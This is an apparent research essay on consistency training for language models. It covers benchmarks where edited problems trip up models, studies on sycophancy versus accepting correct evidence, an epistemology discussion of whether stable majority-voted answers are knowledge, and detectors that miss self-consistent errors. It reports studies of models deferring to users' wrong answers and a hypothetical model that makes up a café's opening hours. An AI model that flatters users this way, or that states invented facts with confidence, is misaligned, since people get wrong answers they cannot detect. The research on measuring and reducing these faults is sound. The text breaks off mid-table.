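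| Model | Original problems | Edited problems | Edited, with instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

Across all the models, scores fell by 52 points on average. The last column shows the results when the models were told that the problems contained no errors, in case they were taking the edits for typing mistakes. The average fall was still 47 points. Thirty-two of the edited text problems had no solution, and many models recognised this in fewer than 10% of cases.

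The fall is this large partly because the annotators chose original puzzles that leading models could already solve. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better. A wrong answer to an edited problem doesn't prove that the model ignored the edit, since the new problem may be harder.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) avoids this last difficulty by counting how often a model gives the old answer. The paper changed one number in school mathematics problems that a model had solved without written reasoning. R1-Qwen-7B still gave the original answer in 31% of cases in English and 51% in Japanese. With written reasoning, the rates fell to 25% and 32%.

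A model can also take an edit into account but miss that the problem now needs a different method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates these failures by editing competition problems in two ways. Simple edits leave the original solution method valid, while hard edits change the wording only slightly but make that method fail. A model that applies the old method to the new numbers will pass the simple version and fail the hard one.

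### Before and after consistency training

These tests show that ordinary models can be too invariant, but not whether consistency training makes this problem worse. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a text-only language model before and after consistency training. The closest evidence comes from models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, trained two such models to give the same answer to reworded questions, then removed the image and checked whether the answer changed. They describe the training loss as the symmetric KL divergence and don't mention a term for correct labels.

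The table gives their results on 98 questions for MedGemma and 78 for LLaVA-Rad. The last column follows by addition from their counts.

| Model | Rewording changes the answer | Stable and the same without the image | Same without the image, stable or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, before | 42.9% | 25.5% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma, five layers trained | 20.4% | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| MedGemma, all layers trained | 4.1% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
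| LLaVA-Rad, before | 30.8% | 65.4% | 79.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 21.8% | 56.4% | 67.9% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan emphasise the third column, which tripled in MedGemma as its answers became more stable. Part of that rise follows from the definition, because an answer has to be stable to count. The last column is a better measure of how much the model uses the image, and it rose less, from 55% to 81%. Even a model that read every X-ray perfectly would match the answer it gives without the image about half the time here, because half of the right answers are "yes". MedGemma therefore started near the level expected of a model that uses the image and ended well above that level.

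LLaVA-Rad, by contrast, became both more consistent and more dependent on the image. On a second, larger set of X-rays, rewording changed only 1.5% of its answers before training, and removing the image changed fewer than 1%. After training, it was less consistent on that set but used the image more. Consistency training can therefore make a model ignore information it should use, but it doesn't always.

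Ordinary accuracy would not reveal the problem. On the second set, where 81% of the right answers are "yes", the partly trained MedGemma was right on 99.6% of the questions where its answer was stable and did not change when the image was removed. These answers count towards robust accuracy, but they are probably not sensitive, since the model might well have said "yes" about a healthy patient too.

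A model can become more consistent without this drawback. In their earlier work on MedGemma, Sadanandan and Behzadan isolated one internal feature that responded to how a question was phrased and could flip the answer. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that setting this feature to zero reduced changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The model's answers also matched its imageless answers slightly less often (63.1%, down from 66.4%). However, the feature was strongly active when a question asked whether a finding was present and inactive when it asked whether one could rule the finding out. Removing it might therefore blur an important distinction, and a test on paraphrases alone would miss this.

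### When the user is right

Training against sycophancy treats a user's opinion as a difference between prompts that the model should ignore. But users are sometimes right, and some bring evidence. Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so their experiments don't show how the trained models treat correct ones. The training that Gupta and colleagues tested also reduced the influence of correct cues. That may be acceptable when the user only states an opinion, but ignoring evidence is a more serious fault.

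In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often an objection made a model abandon a right answer and, separately, how often evidence made it correct a wrong one. After the model answered a question, the user either named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or supplied a reference note supporting the right one. They then used direct preference optimisation to train some copies of the models to keep correct answers under pressure, and others to do this and also accept evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

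| Test set | Pressure training: yields to pressure | Pressure training: accepts evidence | Joint training: yields to pressure | Joint training: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

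On EX-FEVER, the model learned to resist pressure but largely stopped accepting corrections. On PopQA it improved at both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Joint training helped, but across four models and four test sets, the two abilities failed to improve together in 7 of 16 cases. Even before training, all four models accepted a note less often when the user presented its contents as a personal opinion.

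Deferring to users and accepting good corrections may be hard to separate because models produce the two behaviours in much the same way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models switched to an answer suggested by the user and to one suggested by a trustworthy source. The suggestion was correct on half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the source's 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 therefore looked less sycophantic but was also much less willing to accept a good correction. Prompts and adjustments to a model's activations that reduced deference to users also reduced trust in the sources, and the two reductions had correlations of 0.87 and 0.90. Deleting a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the model accept fewer corrections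 from reliable sources.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar side effect of steering a model's activations away from agreement. The model's agreement with users who stated well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, report that their training method, SMART, leaves models more likely to accept corrections. SMART rewards each reasoning step for making the model more certain of the verified answer. The researchers took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models given ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections, while models trained with SMART accepted 65% to 80%. A model that accepted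 every suggestion would score 100% on this test, so the results have to be read alongside resistance to wrong suggestions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2 7B was 48.4% accurate after SMART and 20.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 48.9% with no misleading suggestion.

These users offered no evidence, so the model had to judge the suggestion by what it already knew. It seems to do this better when it can reason before answering. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that even an uninformative challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it can reason first, and that the measured trade-off depends on how long the reply is allowed to be.

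None of these experiments on accepting corrections trained a model with BCT or activation matching. They suggest how such training might change a model's response to a user who is right, but they do not measure that effect.

### Requiring answers to change

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that consistency should be a general goal of training, and they define it to include both invariance and equivariance. An invariance requires $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, so a change $g$ to the question leaves the answer the same. An equivariance requires $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$, so a change to the question produces a matching change $g'$ in the answer. For example, if both cars in the first problem drive twice as fast, the time until they meet should halve, from about 2.3 hours to 1.15.

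They express both kinds of requirement with one score:

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)\big] - 1.$$

$R$ is a relation between two inputs and $S$ is the relation their outputs should then have. The score is −1 if $R$ holds and $S$ does not, and 0 otherwise. For a rewording, $R$ is "these questions mean the same" and $S$ is "these answers mean the same". For the faster cars, $R$ is "the second problem doubles both speeds" and $S$ is "the second answer is half the first". A model that answers "2.3 hours" both times scores −1, whereas an agreement loss would have rewarded it.

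Wrong answers can satisfy such a requirement too. If the model says 4.6 hours and then 2.3, both answers are false but the second is half the first. Answering 0 to both also works, which would suit a model that has collapsed to that answer. Pres and colleagues recognise that training may settle on useless solutions of this general kind. They propose training for consistency alongside the ordinary objective $L$, by maximising

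$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

or adding consistency training afterwards with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Their paper makes an argument and does not test the proposal, but Ma and colleagues' joint training resembles it, because it rewards a model for holding firm in one situation and changing its answer in another. The mixed results suggest that stating both requirements helps but does not guarantee that a model learns both.

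The main drawback is that someone must specify which changes matter. Africa and Mani point out that every consistency method already involves this choice, often implicitly, in the variations it trains on, the outputs it compares and the way it measures disagreement. Pres and colleagues accept that their approach moves the difficulty into writing the constraints, but argue that this makes it easier to handle, because checking whether two answers are consistent is easier than producing consistent answers, and language models can do the checking at scale.

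That reply works best when the relation between questions is easy to state, as in arithmetic. Elsewhere, a model that checks the pairs may overlook the same details as the model being trained. For example, the models that failed on RoR-Bench might mistake the two car problems for paraphrases, although the difference should be easier to see when the problems are side by side. The right relation can also vary with the subject. A user's age should not affect an answer about the Dutch capital, but it should affect one about the dose of a medicine. Pres and colleagues say it is still an open question when consistency training makes models more robust and when it makes them harmfully rigid.

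A rule that different questions should get different answers can fail for factual questions. Changing "capital" to "largest city" changes the right answer for Australia, from Canberra to Sydney, but not for the Netherlands, where both are Amsterdam. To write the correct constraint for each country, the trainer has to know whether its capital is also its largest city.

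## Is a stable correct answer still correct by luck?

Suppose a model switches between two plausible answers on each of 100 questions, such as Canberra and Sydney for the capital of Australia. A trainer samples several answers to each question and trains the model on the most common one. Afterwards the model answers each question the same way however it is worded, and it is right on 60 questions and wrong on 40. Does it know any of the 60 correct answers?

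A defender of the training could argue that the model's correct answers are no longer correct by luck. Before training, whether a user got "Canberra" depended on the wording of the question and on random sampling. Now the model says "Canberra" every time, so that answer is safe relative to the wordings, as are the other 59 correct answers.

One could object that another vote would have made a wrong answer stable, that the same training made 40 wrong answers stable, or that the model doesn't deserve the credit for being right. One could also deny that knowledge requires safety.

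### If the vote had gone the other way

The votes use random samples, so the trainer might not get the same 60 right answers by running the procedure again. To estimate how many would change, suppose that on each question the model favours one of its two answers by 60% to 40%, and that training makes it repeat whichever answer won. With 15 samples, the favoured answer wins about 79% of votes. A result of 60 right answers is then what we would expect if the model favours the right answer on 67 questions and the wrong one on 33:

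$$67 \times 0.79 + 33 \times 0.21 \approx 53 + 7 = 60.$$

If the trainer drew 15 new samples for each of those 60 questions, the right answer would win again on about $53 \times 0.79 + 7 \times 0.21 \approx 43$ of them. On the other 17, the model would end up repeating a wrong answer just as consistently. The same calculation for other numbers of samples gives:

| Samples per vote | Questions on which the model favours the right answer | Right answers after training | Of these, wrong after a repeat vote |
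|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 24 |
| 15 | 67 | 60 | 17 |
| 101 | 60 | 60 | 2 |

After training, the three models would be equally consistent and equally accurate, so neither score would show how easily a model could have learned the wrong answer.

Whether this matters depends on whether a repeat vote is a close situation, meaning one that differs only slightly from what actually happened. It seems at least as close as a lottery win, since using a different random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) is a smaller change than a few balls falling differently.

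An answer can still be correct by luck even though the vote is over by the time a user asks the question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, close situations need not share the same past. In its example, Sally sees red shoes under red lights in a showroom. If the owner could easily have put out white shoes instead, she doesn't know that the shoes are red, even though he chose them before she arrived.

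The vote could have gone differently, even though a computer given the same seed always draws the same samples. Timothy Williamson considers the general worry that nobody could easily have been wrong in a world governed by strict laws. He answers that a ball balanced on the tip of a cone is not safe from falling even in such a world, because its initial conditions could easily have been slightly different. The encyclopedia's article describes this as puzzling for the universe as a whole, since changing the conditions now would mean changing them all the way back. The answer is more straightforward for a training run, because the trainer could have chosen another seed.

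The defender's best reply is to accept that the situations are close but argue that the luck is harmless. Pritchard's *Epistemic Luck* (2005) lists several kinds of luck that do not prevent knowledge, and Lasonen-Aarnio's *Review of Duncan Pritchard's Epistemic Luck* (2007) goes through them. Someone can be lucky to have working eyes after a branch narrowly misses their face. A bystander can be lucky to get the evidence, as when a bank robber's mask slips and she recognises Jesse James. Pritchard's *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (2012) adds Peter, who happens to pass two senior colleagues as they say that the firm will cut budgets by 5%, and hears them clearly. Peter was lucky to hear this, but he knows it. Perhaps the model was likewise lucky to go through a training run that taught it "Canberra", and now knows that Canberra is the capital.

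The comparison is weak in two ways. If Peter had walked past a minute later, he would have had no belief about the budget, but if the vote had gone the other way, the model would have had a false answer. Peter also heard the news from people in a position to know it, whereas the vote only counts the model's own guesses.

These differences don't settle every case. A pupil might happen to take a reliable atlas from a shelf that also holds a badly misprinted one. She has learned from a good source, but she could easily have learned something false. Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades. In the best known, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at one of the few real barns. Most people judge that he doesn't know it is a barn. In a case by Gilbert Harman, Jill reads a true newspaper report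 that a political leader has been assassinated. Television stations are broadcasting a false denial, which she would have seen if she had turned on her set as usual. Harman held that Jill doesn't know about the assassination, but epistemologists remain divided.

Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that harmless luck can be clearly separated from harmful luck. She imagines Henry in a place where currents in the air make people hallucinate barns, so that he switches, without noticing, between seeing barns and hallucinating them. Pritchard treats seeing and hallucinating as different methods of forming a belief. On that view, when Henry sees a real barn, he could not easily have been wrong using the *same method*, so his luck counts as harmless. But he seems no better off than he was among the façades. She worries that we decide which method someone used by first deciding whether they know.

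She also shows why the amount of luck matters. Pritchard's book first defines a lucky event as one that fails to happen in a wide class of nearby worlds, meaning close to half of them or more. By that standard, an answer that wins 79% of repeat votes isn't true by luck, but neither is the belief based on a stopped clock, because the clock is usually reliable and would not have stopped in most nearby worlds. Pritchard ends up requiring that the person avoid error in all relevant nearby worlds, and an answer that loses 21% of repeat votes fails that test.

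For the majority-trained model, the objection is serious when the votes are close and there are few samples. With 101 samples it almost disappears, because a repeat vote would change only two of the 60 answers. In that case the model answers "Canberra" because it already tended to, and that tendency may come from a good source, such as thousands of accurate pages in its training text, or from an accident of which pages it saw.

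### Forty wrong answers from the same training

Even if repeating the vote would change nothing, the same procedure also produced 40 wrong answers. Those errors matter if they share a basis with the right answers, because a belief can be unsafe when its basis could easily have led to a mistake on another question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Pat, who believes whatever she reads on cards drawn from a hat. The first card says that oranges are fruits, and the second says that America is a province of Australia. Her belief about oranges could hardly have been false, but it is unsafe because she could easily have drawn a card that misled her.

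If the model's answer "Canberra" is based on majority training, that basis gives a false answer 40% of the time, and the user could easily have asked one of the questions the model gets wrong. None of the 60 correct answers would then be safe, even on Pritchard's version of safety, which tolerates a few errors in cases that are not very close to the actual one.

Defenders of the answers can say that this basis is too broad, and an example from Lasonen-Aarnio supports them. John, a passer-by, is meticulous about the time but enjoys sending tourists to stations that don't exist. A tourist who asks him only for the time can learn it, although she might easily have asked for directions and ended up with a false belief. To explain how she can learn the time, we have to describe her basis as John's word about the time rather than his word in general.

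How far can we narrow the basis? Suppose the 100 questions ask for capital cities, and the capital is also the largest city in half of the countries. The model answers correctly for about 45 of these 50 countries and about 15 of the other 50.

| Basis for the answer "Amsterdam" | Answers on this basis | Share that are false | Is "Amsterdam" safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority training | 100 | 40% | No |
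| Majority training, for countries whose capital is the largest city | 50 | 10% | Only if the errors are not very close |
| Majority training, for the Netherlands | 1 | 0% | Yes |

If we define the basis of an answer as narrowly as possible, every stable right answer is safe, and the safety condition rules out almost nothing. Pat's belief about oranges would also be safe, since we could say that she relied on the card about oranges. Lasonen-Aarnio makes this point with a mother who hasn't seen her son since he was born, and who believes out of wishful thinking that he has never had an accident. The son is so cautious that he never leaves his house, so her belief could hardly have been false. If we describe her method as "wishful thinking about her son's safety", her belief counts as safe, though she plainly doesn't know that he has never had an accident.

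John's case seems different because he has two habits, one for the time and one for directions, so the narrower description matches a real difference in what produces his statements. Whether a similar difference exists in a model depends on how it arrives at its answers. If it names the largest city whenever it is asked for a capital, the same habit produces "Amsterdam" and "Sydney", and the errors about Australia count against the right answer about the Netherlands. If it recalls some capitals and guesses at others, the recalled answers have a basis of their own and may be safe. The Dutch capital happens to be the largest Dutch city, but this is a fact about the Netherlands and need not affect how the model answers, so it doesn't create a separate basis.

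Facts outside the model might also separate the bases. On Williamson's view, inferring from a ring that someone is married is one basis if that person reliably wears the ring and another if they don't, even when the two rings look the same to the observer. Similarly, a model's majority answer might be a good sign of the truth on subjects where its training text was accurate and a poor sign where the text repeated a popular mistake. We could then treat majority answers on the two kinds of subject as different bases, although nothing inside the model distinguishes them.

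I think this is the most promising defence of some of the 60 answers, but it differs from the one we started with.

 It relies on the accuracy of the training text, and the consistency of the answers plays no part in it.

### The hidden helper

Suppose that every one of the 60 answers is safe on any reasonable choice of basis. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012), Pritchard argues that safety is not enough for knowledge. In his example, Temp forms his beliefs about a room's temperature by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its readings fluctuate at random, but whenever Temp looks at it, someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false, but he doesn't seem to know the temperature.

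Pritchard argues that Temp lacks knowledge because the temperature follows Temp's belief, when the belief should follow the temperature. Safety requires only that belief and fact match across close situations, so no version of it depends on which one follows the other. Pritchard concludes that knowledge also requires that the person's success be creditable to a significant degree to their own abilities.

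A language model could be in Temp's position. Suppose a café's website uses a model to answer customers' questions. Nobody has told the model the opening hours, so it makes up nine o'clock, and consistency training makes it say nine however the question is worded. The owner wants the model to be right, so she reads its answers and opens the café at nine. The answer is stable, true and safe, but the model doesn't know when the café opens.

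Majority training is not a Temp case, because nobody changes the facts to match the model's answers. But the ability condition still applies. Pritchard requires at least that an ability be reliable and that it fit together with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. He doesn't require the person to understand it. In a standard example, a worker can reliably tell male chicks from female ones without knowing how, and Pritchard allows that this could be an ability. The condition therefore doesn't rule out language models merely because they cannot explain their answers. But a procedure that picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time is hardly reliable.

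If the trainer instead secretly checks each vote against an atlas and draws new samples until the right answer wins, all 100 answers will be right, and repeating the procedure would give the same result. But the atlas now decides which answer the model learns, so this is an indirect way of training on verified answers. Unlike Temp's helper, the trainer gets the match the right way round, because she changes the model's answers to fit the facts.

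A stable correct answer might still not be knowledge if the model deserves too little of the credit for it. In another of Pritchard's cases, Alvin has a brain lesion that causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. His belief is true and safe, but it owes nothing to his abilities. Training on a label could be similar, since the trainer adjusts the model's parameters until it produces the right words. But if knowledge required the learner to deserve most of the credit, pupils would know very little of what their teachers tell them. A pupil contributes by understanding what she is told, remembering it and connecting it with other things she believes.

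A model can do some of this too. O'Neill and colleagues trained models on varied examples, and those models could usually apply an invented fact to new questions. This comes closer to meeting Pritchard's requirement that an ability fit together with the learner's other abilities.

Some philosophers reject the ability condition. Milburn (2015), in *Against Mixed Epistemology*, disputes the examples that lead others to combine safety with ability. *A Defense of Anti-Luck Epistemology* replies to Pritchard that excluding luck is sufficient, and argues that safety already depends on ability if we understand it in terms of evidence. Someone who takes this view has to say either that Temp knows the temperature or that his belief isn't safe. Describing his method as reading a broken thermometer, which would normally mislead him, doesn't make his belief unsafe, because Pritchard's story guarantees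 that the helper is there, and so the situations in which the thermometer misleads Temp are not close.

### Knowledge without safety

The opposite doubt is that someone can know something without their belief being safe. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh offered an example in 2004, which Pritchard discusses in his defence of anti-luck epistemology. A person drinks a glass of pure water and believes it is pure. Someone standing next to her has just won a lottery. If that neighbour had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into the glass, and the drinker would have had the same belief and been wrong. Neta and Rohrbaugh say the drinker still knows the water is pure.

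Pritchard doesn't share their intuition. Something in the drinker's surroundings could look and taste like water without being water, and he thinks she would stop claiming to know if she found out how close she had come to being wrong. He suggests that people who credit her with knowledge are confusing her with someone like Peter, who was lucky only to be within earshot. Williamson avoids the problem differently, by counting drinking pure water and drinking doctored water as different bases for belief. The error she would have made with doctored water therefore doesn't make her actual belief unsafe.

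In Juan Comesaña's 2005 example, Andy is hosting a Halloween party at his house, and Judy stands at a crossroads telling guests to take the left-hand road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees him, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to another house. A guest named Juan nearly comes disguised as Michael but decides against it. He asks Judy the way and believes her. He seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have been wrong. Pritchard answers this case as he answers the one about the water. He adds that Christoph Kelp has questioned whether the belief is unsafe at all, since much would have had to be different for Juan to be misled.

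In Kelp's own counterexample, a demon wants Chris to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs, and would alter the clock if necessary. Chris happens to come down at exactly 8:22 and reads the time from a clock that is working properly. Kelp says that Chris knows the time, because the demon did nothing. Pritchard replies that for Chris the clock is no better than a stopped one, since it would have shown 8:22 whenever he came down. He grants that Chris's success is an achievement, but not that it is knowledge. More recently, *Non-Reductive Safety* gave new examples of safe beliefs that are not knowledge and of knowledge that is not safe.

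If any of these examples works, it supports the view that a model trained on verified answers could have knowledge even if its answers are unsafe. Suppose a vandal planned to replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" as Australia's capital in the reference work that supplied the labels, but won the lottery and lost interest. The model's answer "Canberra" would be unsafe if we count the near miss as a close situation. Someone who agrees with Neta and Rohrbaugh could still say that the model learned the capital from a good source.

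The examples give much less support to the claim that the model knows the 60 correct majority answers. In each example the process works as it should, and the possible error never happens: the drinker tastes pure water, Judy gives correct directions, and the clock shows the right time. But majority training taught the model 40 wrong answers. A philosopher can therefore reject the safety condition and still deny that the model knows the 60 right ones.

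If knowledge can be unsafe, the model may have known before training that Canberra is the capital, even though it sometimes said "Sydney". Faghih and colleagues took a similar view when they treated one right answer among several paraphrases as strong evidence of knowledge. On that view, consistency training makes it easier to get at what the model already knew.

### Five other definitions of knowledge

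In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) worked out how five philosophical accounts of knowledge, none of them the safety condition, would apply to a language model. They asked 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, 1 and 2 count as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

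| What knowing a fact requires | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| A true belief that fits with the model's related beliefs | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| A true belief with a justification | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Nothing more basic: the fact is simply among the things the model knows | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| A true belief that results from aiming at the truth (intellectual virtue) | 62% agree | 57% agree |
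| A belief that leads to correct predictions on relevant matters | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

The survey presented the definitions briefly. Fierro and colleagues note, for example, that it left out the requirement that related beliefs fit together, which may have put some philosophers off the first definition.

In a small test, whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew that platypuses are mammals depended on the definition of knowledge. The model said that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the first definition. It meets the second because, when asked to explain step by step why platypuses are mammals, it gave correct reasons and noted that they lack some of the usual features. It also meets the last, because the false belief that mammals don't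 lay eggs leads to correct predictions about nearly all mammals. The researchers tested only a couple of related facts and say that a real evaluation would need many more.

The first definition requires an answer to fit with the model's other answers, which a test on rewordings does not check. A model trained to say "Canberra" under every wording might still say that the Australian capital is on the coast, which is true of Sydney but not of Canberra. "Canberra" would be a stable and correct answer, but it would conflict with the claim about the coast. Training only on rewordings would do little to correct that mistake.

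The definition that both groups preferred comes closest to Pritchard's ability condition. To apply it, Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to training data and checking whether the model can tell reliable data from unreliable data. They also mention research that tries to separate recalling a fact from guessing it by looking inside the model. These are still proposals, and the researchers say that how to identify intellectual virtue in a model is an open question.

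Of the philosophers surveyed, 11% said that language models know something at present and 54% said they don't. Among computer scientists, 34% said they do and 31% said they don't. More people in both groups thought that language models could know something in principle (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The survey dates from 2024, when models were much weaker.

### Comparing four kinds of training

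The objections affect some kinds of consistency training more than others. The table compares training on verified answers in many wordings, training a model to repeat the answer it gives to a plain prompt, training on majority answers, and training that improves a model on related questions.

| Training | When could it easily have taught a wrong answer? | How often is the same basis wrong? | Does the model know the answer? |
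|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answers | If the source is unreliable or a rewording changes the meaning | Rarely, with a good source | Probably, if it can also use the fact |
| Copying the plain answer | If the plain answer was itself a fluke | As often as on plain prompts | Only if it knew the answer already |
| Majority answers | If the vote was close | 40% in the example | Usually only if it knew the answer already |
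| Training that improves related questions | If the improvement is small or uneven | Depends on how reliable the new skill is | Yes, if the skill is reliable enough |

Suppose a teacher looks up the Australian capital in an atlas and has a pupil memorise that it is Canberra. The pupil can't check this or explain why Australia chose Canberra, but most people would say she knows it. Her belief is safe because the teacher used a good source and could not easily have taught her a different answer.

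She is still lucky in another sense, which Pritchard calls reflective luck, because she can't work out just by thinking about it that the teacher is reliable. In *How lucky can you get?*, Goldberg (2007) uses the difference between veritic and reflective luck to sort cases in which people learn from what others tell them, and to ask which kinds of epistemic standing a speaker can pass on. Like the pupil, a model trained on verified answers may have no way to tell that its answers follow a good source.

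A worse form of rote learning is repeating words without understanding them. A pupil who repeats "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in a language she doesn't speak learns the sounds but nothing about Australia. A model trained on one fixed sentence may similarly learn only the wording, and training on varied wordings reduces that risk.

Training a model to copy its answer to a plain prompt is like teaching a pupil not to change her answer when a classmate looks doubtful. She will keep her answer whether she knew it or guessed it. One could argue that a pupil who knew the answer never lost her knowledge, because an answer given under pressure has a different basis from one given freely. Williamson similarly argues that counting flashes of light after drinking orange juice has a different basis if the juice contains a tasteless mind-altering drug. If a user's remark changes the basis in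 the same way, a model's answer to the plain prompt may have been safe before any training, and training only stops the remark from interfering.

A model trained on its majority answers is like a pupil who writes down 15 guesses at the capital of Australia, counts them and memorises the most common one. If Canberra wins by eight to seven, she has learned to repeat a guess, and memorising it doesn't mean she knows the capital. But if she wrote Canberra 14 times because she once read it in an atlas and half remembers it, the count has helped her recover something she learned. Some of the model's 60 right answers may be like this. They would count as knowledge because of what the model learned from its original training text, and the vote would have made them easier to retrieve.

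Unlike all of these, training that improves a model on related questions can make it right about something that nobody told it and that its majority vote had got wrong. The pupil here learns long multiplication and can work out that 12 × 13 is 156. She would also have got 13 × 14 right, so her answer is safe even when we count errors on neighbouring questions, and it is due to her own ability. Wilson and colleagues saw this kind of improvement when training on other problems corrected some of the model's wrong majority answers.

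Even so, the majority answer was wrong on more than a fifth of the test problems. That error rate is too high for the model's right answers to be safe if their basis is its mathematical reasoning in general. They might be safe on a narrower basis, such as reasoning about one type of problem that the model nearly always solves. A model can't work out a capital city by reasoning, so to learn one it doesn't already know, it needs a source that has the right answer.

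## After consistency training, how can known answers be told from lucky ones?

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets "Canberra" six times and "Sydney" four times. The user can see that the model is unsure and look the answer up. After majority training, the model gives the same city all ten times, whether or not it is the right one, so the user no longer gets that warning.

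### Detectors that rely on disagreement

Several methods turn disagreement into a score that flags doubtful answers. The simplest, self-consistency confidence, is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, which is 60% for the model above. Semantic entropy also reflects how the other answers are spread. Another language model groups the sampled answers by meaning, and if $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$,

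$$\text{SE} = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. The semantic entropy of these answers is 1.5 bits. If the model answers Ottawa every time, however it words the answer, the entropy is zero.

Paraphrase-based confidence is estimated by asking a question in several wordings instead of repeating one wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that sampling across paraphrases brought models' confidence closer to their accuracy without reducing that accuracy.

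Researchers usually grade these detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) reports an AUROC of up to 0.887 for entropy across answers to reworded questions, though most of the gain over older methods came from grouping the answers better.

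These detectors fail when a model repeats one mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) called an error self-consistent if the model gave a wrong answer with random sampling switched off and 15 random samples all matched it. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can do worse than guessing (0.5) because a self-consistent error has zero entropy by definition, while some right answers vary a little. Training on a wrong majority answer turns a varying error into a self-consistent one, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

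Even before consistency training, agreement among a model's samples is an unreliable sign that its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that the correlation between agreement and correctness was at most 0.6 across twelve combinations of model and benchmark. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on hard science questions. Among the answers with the highest agreement, 52.5% were right for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a Llama model. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy.

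Reasoning before answering seems to weaken the warning further. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. With reasoning on, this probability rose in all ten comparisons, for instance from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The models made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, but the remaining mistakes looked more like right answers because they matched each other more often.

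### Changing the context instead of the wording

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, proposed a detector called cross-contextual consistency, or C3. It puts a sentence on the same topic, but with no bearing on the answer, in front of the question. For example, a remark that artists can release an EP in any year of their career comes before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. If $P$ is the distribution of a model's answers to the plain question and $P^{\mathcal{E}}$ is the distribution with such sentences added, then

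$$\text{C3} = 1 - \tilde D\big(P, P^{\mathcal{E}}\big),$$

where $\tilde D$ is a distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A model that says "Canberra" 60% of the time with or without the extra sentences also scores 1, so C3 measures resistance to context and not unanimity.

Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers per question from 16 models on six benchmarks. The table shows four of these. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a detector's score and the share of answers that are right. If 60% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, the gap for that group is 0.3.

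| Benchmark | Repeating one prompt | Paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
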